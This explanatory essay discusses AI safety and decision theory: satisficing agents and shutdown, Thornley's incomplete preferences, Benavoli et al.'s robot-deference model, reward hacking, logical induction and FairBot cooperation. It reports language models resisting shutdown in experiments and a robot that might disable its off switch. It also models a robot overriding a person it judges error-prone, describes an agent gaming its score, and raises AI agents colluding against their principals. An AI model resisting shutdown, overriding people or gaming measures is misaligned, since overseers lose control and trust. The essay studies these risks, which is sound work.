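A heuristic agent can still avoid resisting shutdown if it stops searching early. Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and accepts the first plan with at least a 90% chance of success. If it first considers walking to the kitchen, and there is only a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, it goes to the kitchen and never considers its off switch. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 20%, that plan no longer meets the threshold, so the robot keeps searching and may find a plan that starts with disabling the switch.

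Language models have already avoided shutdown in tests. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

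A stable preference for staying on probably wouldn't disappear so easily. The models seem more likely to have followed a rule such as "finish the task" and had no clear way to decide which instruction took priority. This explanation is reassuring about their goals, but an operator who can't turn a system off has much the same problem either way.

The newer tests in *ShutdownMod* (2026) give seven models software engineering tasks and check whether they comply with a request to shut down. The paper acknowledges that an agent would pass if it manipulated its operator into never making the request. It also notes that the models got their goals from their instructions, so the tests don't show what a model would do for a goal it picked up in training.

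### Preferences with gaps and absolute priorities

Some researchers want to keep agents from resisting shutdown by building them to violate the expected utility axioms. Thornley's proposal relies on the agent having a preferential gap about when it shuts down. The world-model theorem gives us no reason to think that competence would remove this gap, since an agent can be excellent at every goal we give it and still have no preference about how long it gets to pursue them.

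*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that an AI also has to allow for gaps in people's preferences. It studies a robot that can carry out a plan, do nothing or let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying it out is worth 2 on average. If the person always knows whether the plan is good, letting her decide is worth 6, because she will stop a bad plan. If she decides wrongly 30% of the time, letting her decide is still worth 3. But if the robot thinks she is wrong more than 40% of the time, it does better by carrying out the plan without letting her decide.

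Developers often train AI systems by asking people to choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and she may choose differently next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a robot that assumes her preferences are complete. The robot might therefore ignore her, treating a preferential gap as an error.

One proposal for making the robot obey a shutdown instruction is to give the instruction absolute priority over its other tasks. If obeying were worth 100 points, the robot would disobey for a task worth 150. Under a lexicographic ranking, which violates continuity, no task would justify disobeying. But if the robot is uncertain and can always make itself slightly more likely to receive and obey the next instruction, it may spend all its time checking the wiring and never do its job. Thorstad argues more generally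 that the solutions researchers have proposed greatly reduce performance.

### Over-optimizing a flawed measure

When a measure of success is slightly wrong, the highest-scoring option may be one that exploits the mistake. Thorstad describes an AI agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head.

This problem depends on how hard the agent searches. Suppose one plan in a thousand cheats by exploiting the measure and scores 100, honest plans never score above 95, and a fifth of the honest plans score at least 80. An agent that picks the best of 5,000 random plans has a 99% chance of cheating. A satisficer that takes the first plan scoring at least 80 has about a 0.5% chance. But if it demands a score of at least 96, it will reject every honest plan and always cheat.

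So a heuristic agent with modest standards mostly avoids the problem while it runs, but it may still inherit the problem from the process that produced its heuristic. Levine gives the example of a company that wants its content recommender to benefit users but measures only how long they spend on the platform. The recommender might follow a very simple rule without searching for anything. But if engineers tried thousands of rules and kept the one that held people's attention longest, the engineers did the searching, and the rule may work by making users angry or anxious.

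Thorstad replies that more capable systems will be less prone to such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, a language model that now has much more capable successors, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. This is some evidence that the model understands the request, but we would learn more by watching what a model does when cheating would improve its score.

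### Logical omniscience

An ideal agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, it is already certain whether the largest prime factor of a given 2,000-digit number ends in 7, because its probabilities must be consistent with the laws of arithmetic. This requires unlimited computation, which Levine considers a serious drawback of the utility-maximizing picture.

For heuristic agents, this difficulty disappears. An agent with no time to factor the number might assign "yes" a probability of one in four, since the last digit is almost certainly 1, 3, 7 or 9, and pay 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is "yes". If the digit turns out to be 3, the agent has bought a ticket that could never have paid. That is a mistake by the strict standard of the Dutch book theorems, but it is hard to see what else the agent should have done.

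The remaining question is how a limited agent should assign probabilities to claims it can't yet prove or disprove. *Logical induction*, a method Levine describes, treats each claim as a stock whose price is the agent's probability. The prices change as the agent discovers more proofs. They must prevent any polynomial-time trader who risks a limited amount from making unlimited profits. This keeps the idea that a rational agent avoids exploitation, but requires protection only from exploiters who also have limited computing time.

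### Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner

Decision theory usually treats the agent as separate from the world it reasons about. A computer program may have to deal with copies of itself, or with other programs that can read its code and predict what it will do. These problems don't depend on the agent having consistent preferences or unlimited computation, so heuristic agents face them in full.

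In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the players are programs that each run the other's code before choosing, every run starts another and the chain never ends. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5% of the time without running the other's code, and otherwise to run it and copy the result. The chain then ends after an average of 20 runs, and both programs cooperate.

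Levine describes another solution, a program named FairBot that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though they seem to face the same regress because each needs a proof about the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

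That version of FairBot may search for proofs forever, but a version that only searches for proofs up to a fixed length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. AI agents that can read each other's code might also cooperate in this way to collude against the people they work for. The world-model theorem is of little help with such cases because it assumes that the probabilities in the environment don't depend on the agent, and an opponent that reads the agent's code will respond to what it finds.
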